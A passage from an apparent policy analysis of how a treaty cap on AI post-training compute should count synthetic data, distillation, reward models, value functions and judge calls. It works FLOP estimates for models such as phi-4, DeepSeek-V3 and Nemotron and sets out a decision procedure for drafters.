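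But exempting all abandoned runs would let a developer train ten copies of a policy with different random seeds, keep the best and report only a tenth of the compute. This is the same as keeping only the best samples, applied to whole runs. A sensible compromise is to count an abandoned run if it supplied weights or training data to the final model, or if it was one of the candidates from which the developer chose that model. A failed experiment that only taught the developer something would not count.

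### Text from a stronger model

A rule could ignore the compute behind a teacher model's text, count only the compute used to generate the text, or also count the compute used to train the teacher.

Microsoft's phi-4 shows how much the choice can matter. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 10 trillion tokens, 40% of them synthetic and another 15% from web pages that a model had rewritten. Phi-4 outscored its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on graduate-level science questions (56.1% to 50.6%) and competition maths (80.4% to 74.6%).

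Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about 25% of the model's pre-training compute, but calls this a relatively extreme case. As a rough check, the usual formula puts pre-training at 6 × (1.4 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and a quarter of that is 2.1 × 10²³. Abdin and colleagues mention about 400 billion synthetic tokens in one place, but the synthetic and rewritten text in their list of training sources adds up to 580 billion. For generation to take 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, GPT-4o would need about 260 billion active parameters if it generated 400 billion tokens, or 180 billion if it generated 580 billion. Both sizes are plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size.

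The true figure also depends on text that never reached the training set. Abdin and colleagues had a model answer each collected question several times, then dropped questions on which all the answers agreed or none did. They also had models criticise and rewrite their own first drafts. Under the contribution test, all the text generated in both processes counts.

If the 25% figure is right, counting the teacher's generation raises phi-4's total from 8.4 × 10²³ to about 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would put the model over the draft treaty's legal limit of 10²⁴.

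It seems safer to count the compute used to generate text for training, whichever model generates it. The best argument for ignoring a teacher model's generation compute is that its text resembles any other dataset. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding reusable synthetic data because it keeps its value for training other models, unlike attempts that depend on the current state of the policy. But a developer could use last week's saved copy of the policy as the "teacher". Even in ordinary reinforcement learning, attempts often come from a slightly outdated policy, so it is hard to separate the policy's own attempts from another model's.

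The compute for generating text should count once, however many times the developer reuses the text. Abdin and colleagues trained on their synthetic tokens 13.8 times on average, but they had to generate them only once.

It is harder to decide whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger teacher model that wrote its data, and Epoch AI leaves this question open in another article. The argument for including it is that the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. As an approximate correction, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model this way. This needs no records from the teacher's developer, but it is crude. Applying the full tenfold correction to phi-4 would give 8.4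 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times the total that includes data generation.

For an independent teacher, the rule should count only the compute used to generate its output. If the rule also counted the teacher's training, and that training had exceeded the cap, any model trained on even a page of the teacher's output would be unlawful. A drafter who wants to stop developers from learning from very large existing models should prohibit it explicitly rather than through a counting rule.

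### Distillation between DeepSeek's models

The reasons for leaving out a teacher's training are weaker when the same developer trains both teacher and student. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's full training at 2.788 million chip-hours, including only 5,000 for post-training. During post-training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning from its R1 models. Casper and colleagues point out that the reported cost of under $6 million left out the teacher, and conclude the true cost was "much greater".

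They were right about the omission but probably overstated its size. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips, training R1 took about 80 hours on the same number, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 chip-hours. The total, about 147,000 chip-hours, would add 5% to V3's. The addition would be even smaller if measured in operations, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. V3 came out before R1, so its teacher may have been an earlier version that took a different amount of compute to train, but that amount would need to have been many times larger to justify the word "much".

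DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so adding all the compute behind R1 to V3's total would count V3's pre-training twice. The total would be 5.7 million chip-hours instead of 2.9 million, a bigger error than leaving R1's compute out. Denain and Wu count a shared base only once when a company releases both the base and a fine-tuned version, and Erben and colleagues recommend the same for merged models.

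*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a newer method that makes the teacher's training more important. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with reinforcement learning, then replaced the general model's own mixed reinforcement-learning stage with on-policy distillation, in which the general model writes the attempts and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to them. The specialists' rollouts never enter an update to the general model, so they fail the text test, but much of what the general model learns comes from them. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports that the makers of Qwen3.5-Omni also trained specialists and distilled them into one general model.

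The European Commission's exemption for training parent models would cover these specialists, which might matter because the larger V4 model is close to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, or 3% below the threshold. Attention, which the formula omits, could make up the difference by itself, but a developer this close to a limit has an obvious reason to move its reinforcement learning into exempt models.

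A rule can prevent this by adding the compute that a developer spent on its own teachers after they split off from the shared base. This rule would cover R1 and the V4 specialists. It wouldn't cover phi-4's teacher, GPT-4o, unless it treated Microsoft and OpenAI as one developer because of their partnership.

### Bought and published attempts

Erben and colleagues argue that a counting rule shouldn't distinguish between companies that generate synthetic data themselves and those that acquire it. They take this as a reason to count neither, but it is an equally good reason to count both. If bought attempts didn't count toward the cap, a developer near its limit could pay another company to do its sampling.

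It is hard to find out how much compute the seller used. The public dataset UltraFeedback contains answers from 17 models, many of them closed, whose developers haven't disclosed their compute. Sometimes the answers are taken without the other company's consent. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models. If each exchange had 2,000 generated tokens and the models had 100 billion active parameters (both figures are guesses), generating them took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a twentieth of the draft treaty's post-training limit.

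Developers could use the seller's figures if the seller provides them. If not, they could use default values, set by a regulator, for the size of the model and the number of attempts behind each attempt delivered. The defaults should be on the high side, so that sellers who know the true numbers have a reason to disclose them.

Exempting published text is reasonable if the developer had no part in producing it. For a developer's own releases, the six-month rule that Casper and colleagues suggest is too weak, because a developer could publish its attempts, wait six months and then train on them without counting them. It would be safer to count any attempts that the developer generated, paid for or commissioned, however long ago they were published.

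### Customer conversations and evaluation runs

When a company trains on conversations with its customers, the text enters an update, so the compute used to generate it counts under both tests. It counts even though the company would have generated the text anyway, because the same is true of other reused data. Exempting customer conversations would also encourage developers to route training questions through their products.

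The rule for rejected attempts would give absurd results if applied to text written for customers. Suppose a 40-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens for customers and the company later trains on one token in a thousand. Generating the selected text took 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but generating all of it took 8 × 10²³. If the unselected conversations counted, ordinary business would use eight times the draft treaty's post-training limit. Customers decided how much text the model wrote, so it makes sense to count only the conversations that the company trains on, from the date it trains on them.

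But any extra sampling the company adds for training should count in full. If a product generates two answers and asks the customer to pick one, the second answer exists mainly to produce training data. Sometimes a company reuses only the customer's question. DeepSeek took some of the questions for its helpfulness reward model from users who had agreed to share them, and generated new answers. The questions required no compute, and the new answers are ordinary sampling.

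Evaluation attempts need a stricter rule than customer conversations, because the developer chooses how many to generate. Once its attempts become training data, an evaluation is also no longer "purely diagnostic" and loses the Commission's exemption. If only the reused attempts counted, a developer could generate 512 attempts at every problem, call this an evaluation, and count only the few successes it trained on. The whole batch should count if the developer trains on any of it or uses the scores to choose training problems.

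Under this rule, the 890,000 attempts that Senghaas and colleagues used to estimate problem difficulty would count. At 10,000 tokens each, they took only about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a rough estimate would be enough. Letting developers omit small items is riskier than accepting rough estimates. Erben and colleagues would let providers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, which may suit a reporting threshold but is too lenient for a cap.

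### One set of attempts, several models

DeepSeek used one set of attempts to train several models. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that DeepSeek collected 600,000 reasoning samples from a partly trained R1, keeping only correct answers, and added about 200,000 non-reasoning samples. It then trained R1 further on all 800,000. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also used the same samples to distil R1 into Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

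A rule could assign the compute used to generate these samples to the first model trained on them, divide it among all the models, or count it in full for each. Assigning it to the first model would let a developer train a small throwaway model first so that the compute counts toward that one. Dividing it has a similar weakness, since each additional model lowers the share assigned to the others. The choice matters most for small models. R1 has 37 billion active parameters and uses about 74 billion FLOP to generate a token, while training on that token once takes 9 billion FLOP for the smallest student and 420 billion for the largest.

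If the cap applies to each model separately, every model's total should include all the compute used for the shared attempts, because each model benefited from all of them. Counting the same compute in several totals causes an error only when someone adds those totals to find out how much compute a company or country has used. If seven models share attempts that took 5,000 chip-hours to create, adding their totals counts 35,000 chip-hours for those attempts instead of 5,000. Developers can avoid the error by giving each batch of attempts an identifier and recording which models used it.

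### A decision procedure for drafters

1. List every batch of model-written text that entered an update, and every batch that the developer used to choose training data.
2. If the developer generated the batch or arranged for someone else to do so, count every token generated, including rejected attempts and groups with equal scores. Apply this to evaluations too, and to attempts that the developer later published.
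3. For customer conversations, count those that the developer trained on, plus any extra answers it generated to obtain training data.
4. For text acquired from another company, count its generation, including rejected attempts. Use the supplier's figures or, failing that, the regulator's defaults.
5. Leave out freely published text if the developer had no part in producing it.
6. If the developer trained the teacher itself, add the teacher's training since it split from any shared base. Leave out the training of independent teachers.
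7. Count an abandoned run if it supplied weights or data to the final model, or was a candidate to become that model.
8. Count each operation once within a model's total. If several models used the same attempts, include the full cost in each total, but only once in any combined total.

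## Deciding whether reward models, verifiers and judge calls count

A reward model or judge model uses compute when it is trained, which happens once and may serve several policies, and again each time it scores an attempt. Running a scorer should count whenever it contains a trained model, because judging can take more operations than sampling and updates combined. If the developer trained the scorer, that training should count in full for every policy the scorer helped to train. Checks by ordinary programs can be left out.

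### The kinds of scorer

In this table, M is the number of active parameters in the scorer.

| Scorer | Output | FLOP to run | FLOP to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | one number per attempt | 2M per token read | 6M per token |
| Step-by-step reward model | one number per step | 2M per token read | 6M per token, plus labelling |
| Value function | a prediction of the final score at each token | 2M per token read | 6M per token, throughout the policy's training |
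| Judge model that reasons | an analysis, then a grade | 2M per token read or written | none if used as it is, about 8M per token if trained by reinforcement learning |
| Program check | pass or fail | almost none | none |

A scalar reward model reads an attempt and outputs a single number. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes these models as using little compute but giving no explanation for their scores. Training them also takes little compute, because preference datasets are small. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. If each answer had 1,000 tokens and the reward model was as large as R1, the training took about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or half a percent of the lower estimate for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

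A step-by-step reward model scores each step of a solution, which helps the policy learn where an attempt went wrong. It can produce all the scores in one pass over the text, so running it takes no more compute than running a scalar model of the same size. Labelling its training data can take far more. Developers often label a step by having a model finish the solution from that point several times and recording how often the answer is right. With 20 steps and eight continuations from each, the model generates about 80 times as much text as the original solution.

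A judge model that reasons writes an analysis before it gives a grade. Papers call it a generative reward model if the developer has trained it for grading, but running it takes the same compute either way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, while generative ones improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. Developers who want better scores therefore have some reason to use large judges, but not all of them do. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a judge with 8 billion parameters scores a policy with hundreds of billions.

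### Value functions

At each point in an attempt, a value function estimates the attempt's final score. The trainer compares this estimate with the actual score to decide which tokens to make more likely. As the policy changes, the estimates go out of date, so the developer has to keep training the value function on the policy's new attempts.

Suppose the developer in the worked run adds a value function with 40 billion active parameters, the same size as the policy, and trains it on the same 1.6 × 10¹¹ tokens:

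- Updating the policy: 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.6 × 10¹¹) = 3.84 × 10²² FLOP
- Updating the value function: 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.6 × 10¹¹) = 3.84 × 10²² FLOP

A rule that leaves out the value function omits exactly as many update operations as the gradient-only count includes. This remains true if the developer makes four passes over the data or keeps only a quarter of it, because the policy and the value function train on the same tokens. If the value function were twice the size of the policy, the rule would omit twice as many operations. The value function's predictions take another 1.28 × 10²² FLOP, as much as all the sampling.

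The European Commission exempts the training of value functions along with that of reward models, but value functions are easier to attribute. A reward model may serve many policies, whereas a value function normally serves only the policy it trains with. The only extra figure an auditor needs is the value function's size. The exemption also favours PPO over GRPO. PPO trains a value function, which would be exempt, while GRPO compares a group of attempts, all of which count if the cap includes sampling. A cap should count both the value function's training and the group of attempts.

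### Program checks

Unit tests and proof checkers are different because they contain no trained model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on a small language model from Nvidia, describes reinforcement learning on 22,000 competitive programming problems. To save time, the developers limited each problem to 50 unit tests. For the model's larger successor, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), each attempt at a software task involved starting a container with the relevant code, letting the policy edit that code and then running the tests.

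Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer can check every step of a proof. As Shao, Luo and colleagues explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a proof written in such a language is guaranteed to be correct once it compiles. The checking is mostly symbol manipulation on ordinary processors. A check that took a full minute on a processor core performing 10¹¹ operations per second would use 6 × 10¹² operations. Generating a 10,000-token attempt with the 40-billion-parameter policy takes 8 × 10¹⁴, so counting every operation in the check would add less than 1%.

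Finding a proof that passes takes the most compute. Shao and colleagues note that AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal proofs, needed intensive computation to reach silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A count that includes sampling already covers the compute used to generate failed proofs.

An exemption for program checks should depend on what the checker contains rather than the chip it runs on. Otherwise a developer could run a small neural judge on ordinary processors and call it a program. If a checker combines a program with a neural model, the rule can ignore the program and count the model. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a rule-based program checks each maths answer first, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model examines those the program couldn't confirm. Even if that model had read every attempt in full, it would have added only about 5% to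 the compute used for sampling from and updating the 7-billion-parameter policy.

### When judging outweighs everything else

Let N be the policy's active parameters, f the kept fraction, and q the number of tokens the judge reads and writes for each token the policy samples. Judging takes 2Mq operations per sampled token, while sampling and one pass of updates take (2 + 6f)N. Judging is therefore the larger of the two when:

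M / N > (1 + 3f) / q

| How the judge works | q | Threshold for M / N, everything kept | Threshold for M / N, a quarter kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the last 500 of 10,000 tokens | 0.05 | 80 | 35 |
| Reads each attempt once | 1 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Compares each attempt with two others | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Compares all pairs in a group of 16 | 15 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

How a developer uses a judge can matter more than the judge's size. The judge in the worked run was five times the size of the policy and read each attempt once, which puts it just above the threshold of 4. In the last row, a judge a third of the policy's size would account for most of the count.

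*Nemotron 3 Nano* shows both effects. The policy has roughly 3 billion active parameters and its judge has 22 billion. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge compared them two at a time, reasoning about both before scoring them. Comparing all pairs would have taken 120 calls per prompt. The developers considered that too much compute, so they arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16 calls.

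The judge saw only the final answers, not the policy's reasoning, which reduces the compute needed for judging. If each prompt had 500 tokens, each response had 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, and the judge wrote 2,000 tokens per comparison, sampling and updates would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per prompt. Even under the scheme with fewer comparisons, judging would take about 3.2 × 10¹⁵, almost three quarters of the total. With all 120 comparisons, it would take about 20 times as much compute as sampling and updates.

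*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) started from the same 22-billion-parameter model and followed a similar recipe, but compared all pairs of responses to get a better training signal. For a group of n responses, that takes (n − 1)/2 times as many calls as comparing them in a circle. By contrast, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) trained its judge to reason more briefly and compared each response with one fixed answer from another model. A count that leaves out judge calls would be the same for all of these choices.

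### Can a bigger judge replace a bigger policy?

Leaving judges out of a compute count would be harmless if larger judges did not improve the policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether they do, using creative writing. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge compared them in both orders, and training made the preferred story more likely. A separate 32-billion-parameter model then compared stories from the trained policies to give each policy an Elo rating, as used to rank chess players.

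The next table combines three of their results with rough operation counts. The counts treat sampling and updates for the 4-billion-parameter policy as one unit and leave out prompts and the reference model. The judges answered without writing any reasoning.

| Judge | Policy | Elo rating | Sampling and updates | Judging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 1467 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
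| 14 billion | 4 billion | 1630 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 1645 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Moving to the larger judge improved the policy almost as much as doubling the policy's size, and the two options use similar total compute. But if the count excluded judge compute, the first option would appear to use half as much as the second, so a developer close to a limit could keep the policy small and enlarge the judge.

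The experiment covers only one kind of writing, and the model that produced the ratings came from the same family as the judges and policies. Among judges that wrote out their reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model worked slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. Judges that skipped the reasoning used less compute but gave better results in seven of eight matched comparisons.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found less reason to use expensive judges. They trained policies of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, with a choice of twelve judges. Always using Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open-weight model, gave scores within about one point in a hundred of the best judge on average. Very poor judges did substantial damage, and one cut the smallest policy's score on the medical questions from 0.29 to 0.03.

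These results are compatible. Plesner and colleagues used off-the-shelf judges to check answers against detailed written criteria, while Raychev and colleagues trained theirs to make an open-ended judgement of quality. A large judge probably helps most where quality is hard to specify. The substitution only has to work in some cases to matter for a counting rule, because a developer under a cap would look for those cases. Where a small judge is enough, counting its calls adds little to the compute total.

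### Estimating calls bought from another company

A developer that buys judge calls from a provider usually knows how many tokens it paid for, but not how large the judge model is. Plesner and colleagues measured what it takes to grade one answer to a medical question. Claude Opus 4.6, which they used to evaluate the trained policies, checked one criterion per call, while the cheaper judges checked up to three.

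| Judge | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6 | 19,991 | 1,330 | $133.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.3 | 5,423 | 75 | $0.77 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.3 | 5,423 | 91 | $0.45 |

Grading compute can be estimated from tokens as 2 × active parameters × tokens. If a regulator's default for a large closed model were 200 billion active parameters, grading one answer with Opus would take about 8.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and grading a run's 96,000 attempts would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Each call repeats the same conversation, so this estimate is somewhat too high if the supplier stores its intermediate results for text it has already processed, as Plesner and colleagues arranged where they could. A developer whose invoice lists stored tokens separately should be able to deduct them.

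The price-based estimate divides the bill by the market price of chip time, then converts chip time into operations in the usual way. At $2 per chip-hour, the price of one grading by Gemma 4 26B buys 0.81 chip-seconds. One grading took 0.51 chip-seconds when Plesner and colleagues ran the model on their own H100s, so the estimate is about 60% too high. That error is acceptable in a fallback method.

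Estimating compute from price works much worse for closed models. Opus cost 173 times as much as Gemma 4 31B but processed only 3.9 times as many tokens. If price depended only on the number of operations, Opus would need about 45 times as many active parameters as Gemma, or 1.4 trillion if all 31 billion of Gemma's parameters are active. That is far more than any openly documented language model uses, so much of the price difference is probably profit and other costs.

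An estimate based on price will therefore usually overstate the compute behind a closed model. A fallback should err in that direction, because it gives developers a reason to obtain better figures. But discounts can lead to an underestimate. One supplier charged Plesner and colleagues about a third of the list price for another judge, and a company could easily sell to its own partner below cost. A rule should require token counts where they exist and otherwise use the list price.

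### Four ways to charge for training a scorer

Training a judge often takes less compute than running it. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, each step of the judge's own training used 1,024 judgements, and each step of the policy's training on preferences required 2,048. Training on a judgement takes about four times as many operations as only producing one, because the judge has to generate it and then be updated. One step of training the judge therefore took roughly twice as much compute as judging one step of the policy's training. Once the policy has trained for more than twice as many steps as the judge did, running the judge has taken more compute than training it.

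But nothing limits how much compute goes into training a judge. In the version of the worked run where the developer keeps a quarter of the tokens, sampling, updates and judging take 8.64 × 10²² FLOP per run. Suppose the developer also trained the 200-billion-parameter judge, generating and training on about 19 billion tokens, which took 3 × 10²² FLOP, and then used it in three otherwise identical runs, each with a different policy. The judge's training and the three runs would take 28.92 × 10²² FLOP in total, while the draft treaty's limit for post-training is 10²³ FLOP.

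| Rule | Total for each policy | Lawful? | Sum of all declared totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the judge's training | 8.64 × 10²² | yes | 25.92 × 10²² |
| Charge it in full to every policy | 11.64 × 10²² | no | 34.92 × 10²² |
| Divide it among the policies | 9.64 × 10²² | yes | 28.92 × 10²² |
| Treat it as a separate run | 8.64 × 10²², and 3 × 10²² for the judge | yes | 28.92 × 10²² |

Excluding the judge's training is the easiest rule to apply, but it doesn't limit how much compute that training can use. A developer could train the judge with 10²⁴ FLOP without changing any figure in the first row.

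Dividing the judge's compute among the policies gives a correct sum, but each policy's total then depends on what the developer does later. When only the first policy exists, all 3 × 10²² counts toward its total, which exceeds the limit. With two policies, each total is 10.14 × 10²², still over the limit. The first policy therefore complies only once the third run starts. A developer could also train some tiny policies with the same judge to reduce the share assigned to each policy. Dividing the compute in proportion to tokens judged would prevent this, but the first policy's total would still change after its training had finished.

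A separate limit for the judge at least prevents developers from training an enormous judge, but it lets them use 10²³ FLOP on the judge and another 10²³ on the policy, twice the limit for what is effectively one project. With two judges, the total would be three times the limit. Drafters who choose this rule should set a much lower limit for scorers than for policies.

For a cap on individual models, the best of the four rules is to count the judge's full training compute toward every policy trained with it. Each policy benefited from all of that training, just as each model trained on a shared set of attempts benefits from the whole set. Adding up the declared totals would count the judge several times, but this matters only to someone calculating the whole company's compute, who can count it once. Developers aren't penalized for reusing a judge, since training a new one for every policy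 would lead them to declare the same totals.

A developer's total should include a judge's training only from the point where the judge split off from a publicly available model. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a judge built on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B, so Nvidia's total would include the training it added but not Alibaba's. The judge in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* is a new variant of one that Nvidia built for an earlier model. If the new judge started from the old one's weights, the training of both would count. If an independent company trained the judge, only the calls to it count.

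### Systems in which scoring carried the result

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a DeepSeek model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Many proofs have no final answer, so a rule can't grade them by checking the answer against a known one. The training signal had to come from a model that could read a proof and find the mistakes.

Shao and colleagues built this verifier first. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the verifier's reward was higher the closer its score was to theirs. But it could give a bad proof the right score while inventing errors. The team therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. With this feedback, the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores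 remained as accurate as before.

The verifier then supplied the reward for training the proof writer. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the developers used more compute for checking. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier examined every analysis that reported an error. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling completely. Shao and colleagues don't report how many analyses they used in training. If the verifier analysed each proof eight times, half of those analyses reported an error, and the meta-verifier checked each of that half eight times, labelling one proof would take 40 model outputs.

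The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human scored 90. These results were not due to training alone, because the model also relied on a long search at test time, with 64 analyses of every candidate proof. Shao and colleagues give no figures for training compute.

The proof writer started from the verifier's weights, which is the most important detail for a counting rule. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined both skills. Training the scorer therefore also trained the policy. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the exemption for reward models applies even when the scorer and the policy are one model, but a model's total also includes the compute behind any weights it inherits. The second provision should prevail, because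 this compute changed the weights that ended up in the final model. Otherwise a developer could relabel part of a policy's training as work on its reward model.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Nvidia's team for the 2026 IMO (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 55 billion active parameters. The system scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal cutoff. For reinforcement learning, the team largely followed DeepSeekMath-V2's reward design and used 512 chips for updates, 512 for generating proofs and 64 for judging. Judging had about 6% of the chips, but its share of the operations could be higher, because judges spend more of their time reading than proof writers do, and a chip performs more operations per second when reading than when writing.

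More of the scoring work took place outside that run. The team also fine-tuned a second copy of the model on 414,890 examples, of which 288,376 (70%) taught it to check proofs or to check such checks. In the competition, this copy both wrote proofs and verified them. A rule that exempted scorers would require dividing this copy's training into a policy part and a scorer part, and there is no sensible way to do that.

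### The case for leaving reward models out

Epoch AI criticises existing rules for leaving out reward models. It argues that feedback quality determines what a policy can learn, and that a developer may generate millions of responses to train a good reward model. Its main example is OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 IMO, which OpenAI researchers credited to a "universal verifier" and reward models. The example shows that scoring mattered, but not that it took much compute, because OpenAI has not published the compute involved.

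*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which two versions of a 30-billion-parameter judge were used to train the same policy. The developers rewarded one version only for picking the better answer, and the other also for giving sound reasons. The policy trained with the second version did better, with a 7% gain on creative writing. A gradient-only count would miss any compute used to improve the judge. But the improvement came from a better training method, so it doesn't show that more compute would have had the same effect.

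The arguments for exclusion are that developers reuse reward models, that nobody can say how much of one belongs to a given policy, and that a short rule is easier to follow. Developers do reuse reward models, though not value functions, so a company's total should count that compute only once. But the compute is still relevant to each policy that benefited from it. Counting the full amount toward every such policy avoids having to divide it among them.

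Simplicity is the best of the three arguments. A large developer may have dozens of small reward models and classifiers, each with its own training history. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute leave out ancillary uses such as synthetic data generation, presumably because outsiders rarely have the figures. But the developer has these figures, and can calculate the compute used to train a reward model with the same formula as for any other training. For small reward models, a generous estimate would be enough.

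Excluding the compute used for reward models, verifiers and judge calls is defensible for a reporting threshold, where the omission would usually be small. Under a cap, developers would have a reason to make the omission large, and DeepSeekMath-V2 shows how naturally a policy can be trained starting from the model that scores it.

### Scorers used only for safety

Casper and colleagues propose exempting work done only to reduce risks to society, and this exemption makes sense for scorers. If a developer near its limit has to choose between a harmlessness reward model and more training on maths, counting both equally gives it a reason to drop the reward model.

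In practice, few scorers are so specialised. The judge in *Nemotron 3 Super* follows written principles, which the developers used to guide the model's behaviour on safety topics and on questions about its own identity. But the judge would not qualify, because they trained it mostly on general human preferences between answers and used it throughout the main reinforcement-learning stage, then in a later stage to improve instruction-following and overall quality. A task's name isn't a reliable guide either. One of the two environments that the developers list under safety trains the model to refuse fewer harmless requests, which makes it more useful but doesn't reduce any risk to society.

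An auditor could use two tests. The first is to give the scorer pairs of answers that are equally safe but differ in correctness. A scorer that only measures safety should score the correct answer higher about half the time. If it favors the correct answer much more often than that, it is also training the policy to be correct. The second is to train two small copies of the policy, one with the safety scorer and one without, and compare them on ordinary benchmarks. This takes more compute, but it can reveal side effects that the first test misses.

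Exempting a scorer that passes would leave little compute uncounted. In the worked run, a scalar safety model with 8 billion parameters that read every attempt would use 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 5% of the compute used for sampling and updates. A rule could therefore exempt dedicated safety scorers up to 5% of the policy's total and count anything above that. The developer would still declare the scorer's full compute. The attempts it scores and the updates that follow would count as usual, because the policy could also gain other abilities from them.

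## Setting the limit once the count is defined

A cap's strictness depends on both its number and the rule for what counts toward it. Suppose negotiators limit post-training to 10²³ FLOP, counting only gradient updates, and later decide to count sampling and scoring too. Keeping the same number would then make the cap stricter. Raising the number wouldn't fully offset the change, because developers would need different increases.

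### The draft limits and the worked run

Against the draft treaty's monitoring line of 10²² FLOP and its post-training limit of 10²³, the worked run fares as follows:

| | Everything kept | Result | A quarter kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-only count | 3.84 × 10²² | monitored | 0.96 × 10²² | unmonitored |
| Sampling-inclusive count | 5.12 × 10²² | monitored | 2.24 × 10²² | monitored |
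| Whole-pipeline count | 11.52 × 10²² | prohibited | 8.64 × 10²² | monitored |

If the developer keeps everything, whether the run is lawful depends on which compute is counted. The draft probably counts sampling but is unclear about scoring, so this run is at half the limit if scoring is excluded and 15% over it if scoring is included.

If the developer keeps a quarter, the run is lawful under every way of counting. But the gradient-only count puts it just under the monitoring line, so the developer wouldn't have to declare a run that takes 8.64 × 10²² operations in all. This is arguably the worse failure, because an inspector can correct a bad count only if the run was declared. Drafters who settle for a narrow count in the prohibition should still use a broad one for the monitoring line. A rough estimate is good enough for that line, since a developer that crosses it can still train, with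 approval and oversight.

The conversion between the narrowest and broadest counts follows from the earlier formulas. With f as the kept fraction, N and M as the active parameters of the policy and the judge, and q as the number of tokens the judge processes per sampled token, and leaving out any training of auxiliary models:

whole-pipeline count / gradient-only count = 1 + (1 + qM/N) / 3f

| | No judge model | Judge five times the policy's size, reading each attempt once |
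|---|---|---|
| Everything kept | 1.33 | 3 |
| A quarter kept | 2.33 | 9 |

If the drafters switch to the whole-pipeline count and triple the limit to compensate, the developer that keeps everything and uses the large judge can do as much as before. The one that keeps a quarter can do a third as much as before, and a developer that keeps everything and checks answers with a simple program can do 2.25 times as much.

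The drafters would do better to describe the largest run they are willing to allow, including its judge and its discarded attempts, and set the limit at that run's total under the new rule than to convert an old number. The new limit will be stricter or looser than the old one for a developer with a different recipe, which is the purpose of switching to a broader count.

These factors are large compared with the other uncertainties in choosing a number. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites a threefold annual fall in compute requirements. At that rate, a definition that leaves the count uncertain by a factor of three matters about as much as a year of progress in methods, and a factor of nine matters about as much as two years.

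The limit also has to allow for measurement error. If a cap adopted the European Commission's 30% tolerance, a developer that declared 8.64 × 10²² FLOP might have used 1.12 × 10²³. The cap could therefore require the top of the developer's range to stay below the limit. The highest acceptable declaration would then be about 7.7 × 10²² FLOP, and the second run would have to use less compute.

### What a limit on pre-training alone might do

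No government has yet enforced a training-compute cap, so there is no direct evidence of how developers respond to one that leaves out reinforcement learning. The closest evidence is an argument between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 about a different measure, pre-training loss. Loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text held back from its training, so lower is better.

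Caputo (2025) raised the worry behind this argument earlier, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. The paper pointed out that the AI laws then in preparation were mostly based on the assumption that larger pre-training runs were the way to get more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods.

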